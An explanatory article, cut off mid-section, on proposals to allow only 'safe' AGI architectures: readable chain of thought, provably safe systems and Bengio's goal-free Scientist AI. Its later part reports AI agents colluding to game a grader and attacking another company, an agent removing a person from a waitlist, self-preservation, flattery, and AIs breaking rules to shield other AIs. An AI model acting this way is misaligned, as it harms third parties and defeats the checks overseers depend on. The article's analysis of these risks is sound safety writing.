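# Restricting AGI to architectures deemed safe: the arguments for and against

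## What an architecture requirement is

An architecture requirement is a rule or commitment that allows or forbids an AI system because of its design. Some AI safety researchers want such requirements for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people across most intellectual work. Proposals include allowing only systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety, allowing only systems that have no goals of their own, building limits into a system's objectives, and requiring a system to reason in text people can read. Critics argue that safety does not come from the architecture, that nobody yet has a safe architecture, or that no government could write such a rule precisely and enforce it.

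Suppose a company has two systems that score equally on every safety test. The first works through a hard problem by writing out its steps in English, where a person or another program can follow them. The second does the same work in internal numbers and shows only its answer. A rule that permits the first and forbids the second is an architecture requirement. The test scores can't justify this rule, so its defenders need another reason, presumably that the written steps would reveal some of the problems that tests miss. The company will ask why it should give up a system that passed every test.

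The case is only partly invented. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the company's 2023 model (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If so, Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning. Real systems can fall between the two in the example, so a rule would have to specify how much unwritten reasoning is too much.

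### Some terms

AGI has no agreed definition. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) identifies generality as AGI's distinguishing feature. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers, whereas a person can learn both. Companies tend to also require a level of performance, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical operations, usually arranged in layers. Programmers choose the arrangement, but training sets the numbers (the "weights") that determine what the network does, so nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code. Most of today's leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer produces text a small piece at a time and runs through a fixed stack of layers for each piece, which limits how many steps of computation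 it can do in sequence before it has to write something.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working toward an answer. Developers adopted the technique to make models more capable, and Linch (2026) calls being able to read this reasoning an accidental safety benefit in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*. Reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese".

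In reinforcement learning, developers let a system try things, score the results and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is a common way to make agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models because agents can act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Reinforcement learning can cause misalignment because the score measures results, and a system may get good results in training while pursuing a different goal.

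### Two senses of "architecture"

In the narrow sense, an architecture is the structure of a model's computation, made up of its layers, memory and the paths information takes. In the wide sense, it is the whole design of a system, including the training objective, the surrounding code and what each part is allowed to do. The difference matters because two networks with identical layers can behave quite differently if one has only learned to predict text and the other has had months of reinforcement learning.

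The rule about readable reasoning comes closest to the narrow sense. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on a neural network's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation the network can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as text. But the narrow sense is still not quite enough, because the version of the measure that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues propose in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) needs the training recipe and the deployment configuration as well as the architecture. Deployment matters because a diagram of one network would not show whether agents pass internal numbers to one another instead of text, a case covered by Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

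Most of the other proposals use the wide sense. One example is Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call its approach to safety "architectural" but note that it is still a neural network. Developers would train it from scratch for a different objective and divide it into a world model (a representation of how the world behaves, used for prediction) and a part that answers questions.

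Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two senses. Showing that the same transformer can turn out harmless or dangerous, depending on its training, is an argument against relying on architecture in the narrow sense, but not against Bengio's proposal to change the training. The two senses also require different inspections. An inspector could check a rule about layers against a technical description, but checking a rule about the whole design requires knowing how the company trained the system and what it then connected it to.

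### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a safer design is preferable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises companies to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. The advice applies only until interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internals directly, offer similar insight. A company could follow it and still build a latent-reasoning model if it thought the gain was large enough.

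A stronger claim is that developers should be required to use a particular kind of design. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that if researchers discovered a way of building AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might need to require safe-by-design architectures for every model above some level of capability. Without waiting for such a discovery, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give one international institution a monopoly on advanced AI and have it restrict the training of today's opaque models. If the institution could not prove a model safe, it would stop building until new evidence arrived.

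The strongest claim is that only one kind of design is acceptable. Tegmark and Omohundro make it in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems* (2023), "the only path to controllable AGI".

A person can accept either of the last two claims without the other, though they are easily confused. A legislator might require readable reasoning as a precaution while thinking that other methods could also work. Someone else might believe that only proof will do and still oppose a law because rival states would ignore it. The evidence against each claim also differs. One convincing example of a safe system without a proof would refute Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle but would not weaken the Frontier Model Forum's advice.

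### The argument in five premises

Advocates of these requirements seldom set out their reasoning in full, but most of it fits a single argument:

1. Current designs tend to produce dangerous goals, or to hide them.
2. Testing cannot rule this out.
3. Some other design excludes the failure by construction.
4. That design can be capable enough to be worth having.
5. Governments or companies can enforce the restriction.

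If all five hold, there is a strong case for building AGI only with the other design. A mere preference requires much less, only that one design be somewhat easier to oversee at a similar cost. The "only path" claim requires all five and also requires ruling out every other remedy, including better training and better monitoring.

The first premise contains two worries, one about an AI system's goals and one about what it might hide. Scientist AI addresses the worry about goals. Researchers expect agents that pursue open-ended goals to find deception and power useful for almost any of them, and on this view a system that only explains and predicts should be less prone to deceive or seek power. Rules about readable text mainly address the worry about hiding. They are meant to keep the evidence visible without changing the system's goals.

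Every proposal for a binding rule depends on the second premise. If tests could settle whether a finished system was safe, it would be enough to set an outcome rule, which specifies the result a system must achieve and leaves the design to its developers. Proponents give several reasons to doubt that tests can do this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out that a general system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users foresaw, so one cannot check its behaviour in every setting and must instead verify what it is trying to do. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a system might improve rapidly during training, before any auditor sees it. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* says that tests of how well people can monitor a model cover only a few behaviours that testers already know to look for. A model may also notice that it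 is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes evaluations that still work when this happens among its priorities.

Those who want proofs rely mostly on the third premise. Tegmark and Omohundro define a provably compliant system as hardware, software, a social arrangement or any mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Designs that limit an agent's objectives depend on the same premise. Dung and Mai mention one family, POST agents, whose designers intend them not to resist shutdown. The claim for readable reasoning is weaker, since a standard transformer can still do some thinking unseen even though it cannot reason at length without writing.

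Proponents disagree about the fourth premise. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI through "safer and more transparent architectures", without going significantly past the frontier systems of the time. Hausenloy and colleagues are less optimistic, conceding that the safer designs they know of cannot compete with black-box systems that use more computing power. Dung and Mai call what a developer gives up to be safe a "safety tax", and give an example of a proposal that fails because of it. AI at the 2010 level could not cause a catastrophe, but "only build 2010-level AI" is a hopeless plan because too many people would gain by breaking it.

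Anyone who makes Hausenloy and colleagues' concession must rely heavily on the fifth premise. Their own plan is a global ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations outside the consortium, about a twentieth of the estimate Aguirre gives for GPT-4. They chose to limit computing power partly because every architecture needs it, but for the same reason the limit does not distinguish safe designs from dangerous ones. It stops everyone outside the consortium from exceeding it and leaves the choice of design to the people inside. Redwood Research's proposal is much milder and does concern design. Companies would report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and outsiders would verify the reports, possibly by interviewing employees. People who doubt the last two premises could instead follow the researcher Paul Christiano, who argues for aligning the systems that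 companies are likely to build anyway.

### From inspectable methods to design restrictions

People wanted AI they could inspect before large language models existed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky began their chapter with the example of a bank that uses software to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank withholds applicants' race from the program, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is a complicated neural network, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it uses decision trees (chains of simple questions) or Bayesian networks (maps of which factors make which others more probable), an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. They concluded that AI methods should be transparent to inspection as well as powerful. They were expressing only the weakest kind of preference, and their example concerned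 ordinary software. They thought the task would be harder for AGI, because someone would have to verify the system's aims.

The drawback was already plain when Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in print in July 2014. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the view that safety-related fields regard neural networks "with suspicion" because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input. It also quotes the view that methods people can interpret usually predict less well than methods that are hard to interpret.

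Companies then turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Aguirre dates its run of successes from about 2015 and says the computation used in the largest training runs grew a hundred-million-fold over ten years. In 2025 Dung and Mai wrote that all state-of-the-art general-purpose systems followed the deep learning paradigm. The inspectable methods had fallen too far behind for a preference for them to guide what companies built, though nobody had shown that inspection was unimportant.

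Proposals to restrict design returned in 2023 in a more demanding form, with Tegmark and Omohundro's paper in September and the MAGIC proposal in October. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had compared methods that programmers could already use, whereas the newer proposals mostly favour designs that do not yet exist at the scale of AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures.

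Readable reasoning is the exception, because companies already had it. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper asked developers to evaluate how well people could monitor their models' reasoning and to report the results. When the argument over Astra broke out in September 2026, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper.

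## Allowing only systems that come with a safety proof

The strictest proposal would let a powerful AI system run only if it came with a mathematical proof that it was safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least numerical ones. He compared AGI without such bounds to a drug sold with no figures on how many patients will get bad side effects. The full argument is in *Provably safe systems*, which he wrote with Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research.

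### Why proof might be the only path

The argument for requiring a proof begins with the failures that testing misses. Testers fix the failures they find, but a hostile AGI, or a person using one, will look for the rest, and if the AGI is much more intelligent than the testers, it will probably find some. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, gives reasons to worry about this even before AGI arrives. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a trigger in a model, and detecting that trigger is cryptographically hard for anyone who does not already know it.

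The next premise is that a system without a safety proof must have a hole in it. Tegmark and Omohundro base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe. This is right in principle, since one could prove a finite machine safe by checking every state it can reach. In practice, though, a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof might exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a hole, and an adversary would also have to search for any hole that does exist.

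The proposal's appeal comes from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. Even a superintelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem. People can rely on a proof without understanding it, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is extremely hard. The proof language Metamath has a checker about 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and its proof, as long as it didn't also write the checker.

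Tegmark and Omohundro add that people need to see and check the proof, because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture other kinds of evidence. They conclude that proof is the only path, but they use the phrase in two ways. Sometimes they mean that nothing else guarantees safety, which is close to true by definition. Elsewhere they write that their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, which doesn't follow from the premises. That claim also requires that a hostile AGI will exist, that it will find a fatal gap, and that no defence short of proof would stop it.

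Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile systems because open models spread. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, the weights leaked within a week, and an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. Care at the leading companies would not prevent this. So they want to protect the machines AI runs on and the equipment it might misuse, as well as the AI systems themselves.

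### Specification, code, hardware and extraction

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with a specification that people would write, with AI helping them notice what they had left out. The early targets are modest, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" would come later.

AI would then write proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy the specification when run. George Necula proposed the idea in the late 1990s for much simpler properties. People did this work by hand for the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, but it took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make it easy because finding a proof is a search problem, and AI had already mastered huge searches in chess and Go. Breaking a proof into parts shrinks the search. If every extra symbol doubles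 the number of candidates, a 40-symbol proof means searching about a trillion candidates, but two 20-symbol halves mean only about two million. The reduction depends on finding a good place to divide the proof.

The plan also calls for hardware that runs only proven code. Chips would check a program's proof before running it, and similar checks would control drones, factories and laboratory machines. In one of the plan's scenarios, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. The hardware needs protection because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, attackers have already broken into formally verified systems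 by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

The remaining part, extraction, is the one Tegmark and Omohundro call controversial. They think the insides of language models are far too messy to verify easily, so powerful deployed programs would generally not be neural networks. Networks would still do the learning, because improving a network through many small numerical adjustments is much easier than searching through every possible Python program. Once a network has found a good method, ordinary code should be able to carry it out about as efficiently. Either the AI would write down what it had learned, or another AI would examine its network and translate the contents into code.

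Tegmark and Ziming Liu have done this on a small scale. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into Python, and then proved in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, that the result adds any two numbers correctly. But people already knew how to program addition, and the plan requires the same for abilities that nobody knows how to program, such as holding a conversation. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge one can extract grows with the network's intelligence. He said that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If he is right, extraction works best on the most dangerous systems. He and Omohundro had conceded in 2023 that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could do this for itself, by which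 point it could be too late.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader version, which they call guaranteed safe AI, that requires a system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier produces the guarantee by showing that the system's effects on its surroundings, as predicted by a world model, stay within a safety specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that nothing will go wrong. Bengio, one of the co-authors, makes this kind of argument for Scientist AI.

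They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak versions | Strong versions |
|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None (0); a trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3); models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4); no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
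| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None (0); the intuitions of human judges (1); ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | AI-written parts, all audited by people (5); comprehensive hand-written rules (6); everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee (0); improvised tests (1); standard tests (2) | A measure of how much remains unchecked after a limited time (8); a sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9); the same, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

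"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes a guarantee as strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

This version requires less of the AI than Tegmark and Omohundro's does. The main system can be a huge neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Such a rule would therefore restrict architecture only in the wide sense, because companies could still use transformers but could not let them act without the verifier's check.

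The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much it weakens when the model may be wrong. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is correct.

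### What a specification can leave out

An obvious specification for a program that sorts lists is that each item in the output must be no larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does.

The fix is to require that the output contain the same values as the input, each appearing the same number of times. If the specification required only that every value in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even the full requirement doesn't limit how long the program takes, so a program that would need a century to sort a customer database could pass.

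A program that has been proved correct can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that writes programs for competition problems and proves them correct in Dafny. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, it produced 52 verified programs. When the researchers translated these into Python and ran the original tests, 44 ran out of time, two ran out of memory and only six passed. The translation may account for some of the slowness, but the proofs did not cover speed or memory.

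Specifications can also be wrong by accident. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of tasks that AI models had solved. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The models sometimes gave trivial solutions when a weak specification allowed them.

It is easy to see that an empty list is the wrong answer, and one more line in the specification rules it out. "Do not harm people" is much harder to fix. Suppose a company wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification must include a detailed model of the world. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone must find a reliable way to determine what a neural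 network believes. Even a perfect model of the consequences would leave some cases unresolved, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

The specification could use something easier to measure than harm itself, such as reported injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal circumstances may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. A system judged on reported injuries could do well by discouraging reports. They also consider learning the specification from data about human preferences, but different preferences can fit the same data, and more data of the same kind doesn't always show which is right.

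Their more promising suggestions avoid defining harm in general. For example, a carmaker can specify that a car must not hit anything, which doesn't require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A designer can also demand more than safety requires, such as that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This condition is easier to state than safety itself, but an AI that satisfied it might not be very useful.

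### How well AI writes verified code

In his November 2025 talk Tegmark reported that AI, given only a specification, could write the program and the proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. The figures come from Bursuc and colleagues, whose co-authors include Tegmark, and they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models did noticeably worse:

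| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust (with the verifier Verus) | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Tegmark also said that success at an easier task, proving that existing programs meet their specifications, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score, while the 96% combined the results of several. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, so the improvement was smaller than his comparison made it appear.

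All these numbers are now out of date. Lean was the weakest language, and the best single model in the 2025 study solved only 15% of VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. In August 2026, *P³* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 69% of them with ordinary Lean tools and 75% when it planned the program and the proof together. By November, according to *Eureka* (2026), four agent systems had each proved at least 84.7%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because some systems are given the finished program. General-purpose models without an agent's tools still solved less than 20%, even with 128 attempts, which suggests that much of the gain comes from letting a system read Lean's error messages and revise its work.

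Proofs have also become cheaper. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that proved every theorem in another benchmark at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. According to the paper, it is not yet known how well this will carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

Most of these tasks are short, and larger programs remain harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 code repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write programs whose parts worked together and prove that they met every specification. The best agent in August fully solved 27 repositories, and ten were not fully solved by any agent. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the shared library of intermediate results they needed. Better models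 may well learn to do this, and the results don't suggest a permanent barrier.

### Two institutions

David Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to develop these ideas. According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

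The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to fund specialised AI for writing proofs because every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The agency moved £18 million into tools that frontier models could use and cancelled a planned round of applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false.

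Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still funds proofs, but its success no longer depends on anyone agreeing to require them. Eight new projects share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

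The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), announced in 2026, has a longer-term aim. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want AI safety to develop as cryptography did. Codemakers once invented ciphers, watched people break them and fixed the flaws. Researchers later defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions, and some of those systems have withstood decades of attack.

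RESI proposes to define safety goals, design mechanisms that achieve them and prove which goals are impossible. It also plans to study whether guarantees survive when people combine models with tools and institutions, since parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, but its approach may not transfer. Cryptographers can define a good cipher in purely mathematical terms, by what an attacker without the key can work out from a message. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a safe superintelligence, and RESI so far offers a research programme rather than a definition.

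### Proofs and the physical world

The main objection, set out in Andrew Dickson's August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the world isn't one. NASA engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the code was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would avoid a short circuit or land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars verify parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

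Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. An AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

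The last reply is good, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, isn't satisfied with it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather list specific threats and work out whether each could happen. The second reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's world model may also be inside a neural network that no person can audit.

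People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI, so they suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and proving that the system is safe for all of it. This would work for a robot that must avoid people whichever way they walk, but not for a chatbot, because hardly any answer is provably safe if users might do anything with it.

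The dispute over DNA shows that the difficulty of a safety proof depends heavily on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software should produce only biological designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to a body would mean simulating about 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading effort in 2022 had simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Hatfield-Dodds said that meeting the requirement would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

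A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The commenter is right that this is far more achievable, but it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list, including new ones, which are what people most fear from AGI. Dickson's criticism still applies to the broad claim, though not to this narrower one.

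Even a correct safety proof helps only if it applies to the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the wiring matches the design in the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell which program is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering, but this requires a model of every physical attack. Ammann treats how to verify the match as an open question and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security might help.

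### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds considers direct proofs about large networks hopeless. Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating these as exact real numbers would make the tools simpler, but computers round them, so the conclusions would be about a different system.

Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, so they want to replace networks with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds answers that ordinary code won't match machine learning at what it does best, so developers will keep using networks for some tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks. The evidence so far favours him, because the skill that a system has extracted from a network is binary addition, which is far simpler than diagnosing a disease.

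A partial solution is to train a network to produce a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the desired property and is much easier to check than to find. Engineers have long used certificates called Lyapunov functions to show that a control system will stay stable. Ammann hopes that learned versions could do the same for a neural network running a power grid. However, stability has a fairly clear definition for a grid, and there is no similar definition for a general assistant.

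### What better theorem provers change

AI has made the most progress on two steps of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, writing code and proving it correct, which they described in 2023 as the two really hard ones. In 2026 an agent can often do both for a small program, which weakens the old complaint that verification takes too much expert labour. Dickson had expected AI to help with theorem proving but doubted whether it would help with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. The new benchmarks don't settle this, because they give the AI the specifications.

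AI can help to some extent with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft or to find cases on which two drafts disagree. Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. The proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this kind of check would not catch the flaw in the first sorting specification, which requires an ordered list but allows items to disappear. That specification can be satisfied, and a correct sorting program satisfies it, so somebody would still have to notice the flaw.

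Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. Better theorem provers make it reasonable to ask for proofs about narrower things, such as a firewall or the software that confines an AI agent. They don't supply a model of the human body, show that a chip matches its design, or turn a language model into readable code.

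A law requiring proof that an AGI is safe, in Tegmark and Omohundro's sense, would currently amount to a ban, because nobody can write the specification or extract the program. Tegmark would probably accept the delay, since he thinks controllable tools can deliver much of what people want from AI, including cures for cancer, if developers take their time.

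## Allowing only systems that predict and have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks systems that only make predictions could give people much of what they want from AI. His design, Scientist AI, can have at its center a huge neural network that nobody fully understands, and it doesn't require anyone to turn that network into readable code. The network's safety should come from the data and the objective that developers train it on.

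### Goals that nobody specified

According to *The Manila Times* (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026), Bengio said in September 2026 that serious risks arise when three conditions occur together: a system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it act. Cybersecurity and monitoring address the last condition, but he expects sufficiently capable systems to get past them, perhaps by persuading a person to help. Companies are deliberately making systems more capable, so he focuses on the goal.

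Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces unintended goals to the two main stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate a vast amount of text by people who were pursuing their own goals, and it can pick up their behaviour along with their knowledge. Self-preservation is a common theme in this text, so a model might imitate it when someone plans to replace the model.

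Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, including the approval of human raters. Pleasing raters is a vague goal, and raters often score a flattering answer higher than a true one. A system may also learn to keep itself running or gain control over its surroundings as a means to other goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify and may not be able to detect from a system's answers.

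Several incidents in 2026 support part of this account. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work independently but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers and expected the automated grader to reject answers obtained that way, although it checked only whether answers were correct. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. In a more ordinary case, an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent removed the person at the front.

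Reward explains both cases better than imitation does, because the agents' misbehaviour helped with their assigned tasks. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation might explain behaviour that doesn't help, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Bengio presents both explanations as hypotheses. If imitation turned out to be harmless, developers could avoid the problem by changing only the second stage of training, and Bengio's design would lose one of its main reasons for rewriting the data in the first stage.

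### What Bengio wants to restrict

Bengio came closest to asking for a rule about design in May 2023, when he proposed AI modelled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment, in a post on his website titled *AI Scientists*. He argued that if such a system could provide the benefits people want, they would not need to solve the alignment problem. He said this would suggest a ban on powerful autonomous systems that act in the world "unless proven safe", which would still allow an agent that came with a proof. He doubted that international politics was ready for the coordination a ban would need. He also suggested using an AI scientist to estimate the harm that another system's actions might cause.

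*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, gave the proposal its present name, Scientist AI, and offered it as an alternative to building general-purpose agents. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued for also using it to monitor agents, and called for regulation. By September 2026, he and Lu were describing it as one of several layers of protection, alongside limits on what agents can access, independent checks and monitoring. This approach assumes that companies will keep deploying agents.

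Later that month Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, at a session where executives from three leading AI companies also spoke (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wanted licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and reports of all security incidents. He also called for work on AI that is "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements", but he did not mention Scientist AI or name any design that governments should require.

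Bengio asks governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe, and offers Scientist AI as one way to do so. Under the rules he described to the Security Council, a regulator could license an agent if its developers made a convincing case that it was safe. A law allowing only predictors would be stricter. His demands would justify such a law only if no other kind of system could be shown to be safe, which he did not claim in the speech.

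### How Scientist AI works

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is building the system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions available to a system. It proposes a system with as much intelligence as possible, hardly any goal-directedness and only limited affordances.

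The first step, called contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. Software would store direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset would record that the Society wrote this, which is true. If people flooded the internet with such claims, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them, whereas Scientist AI should mostly learn more about the people making them.

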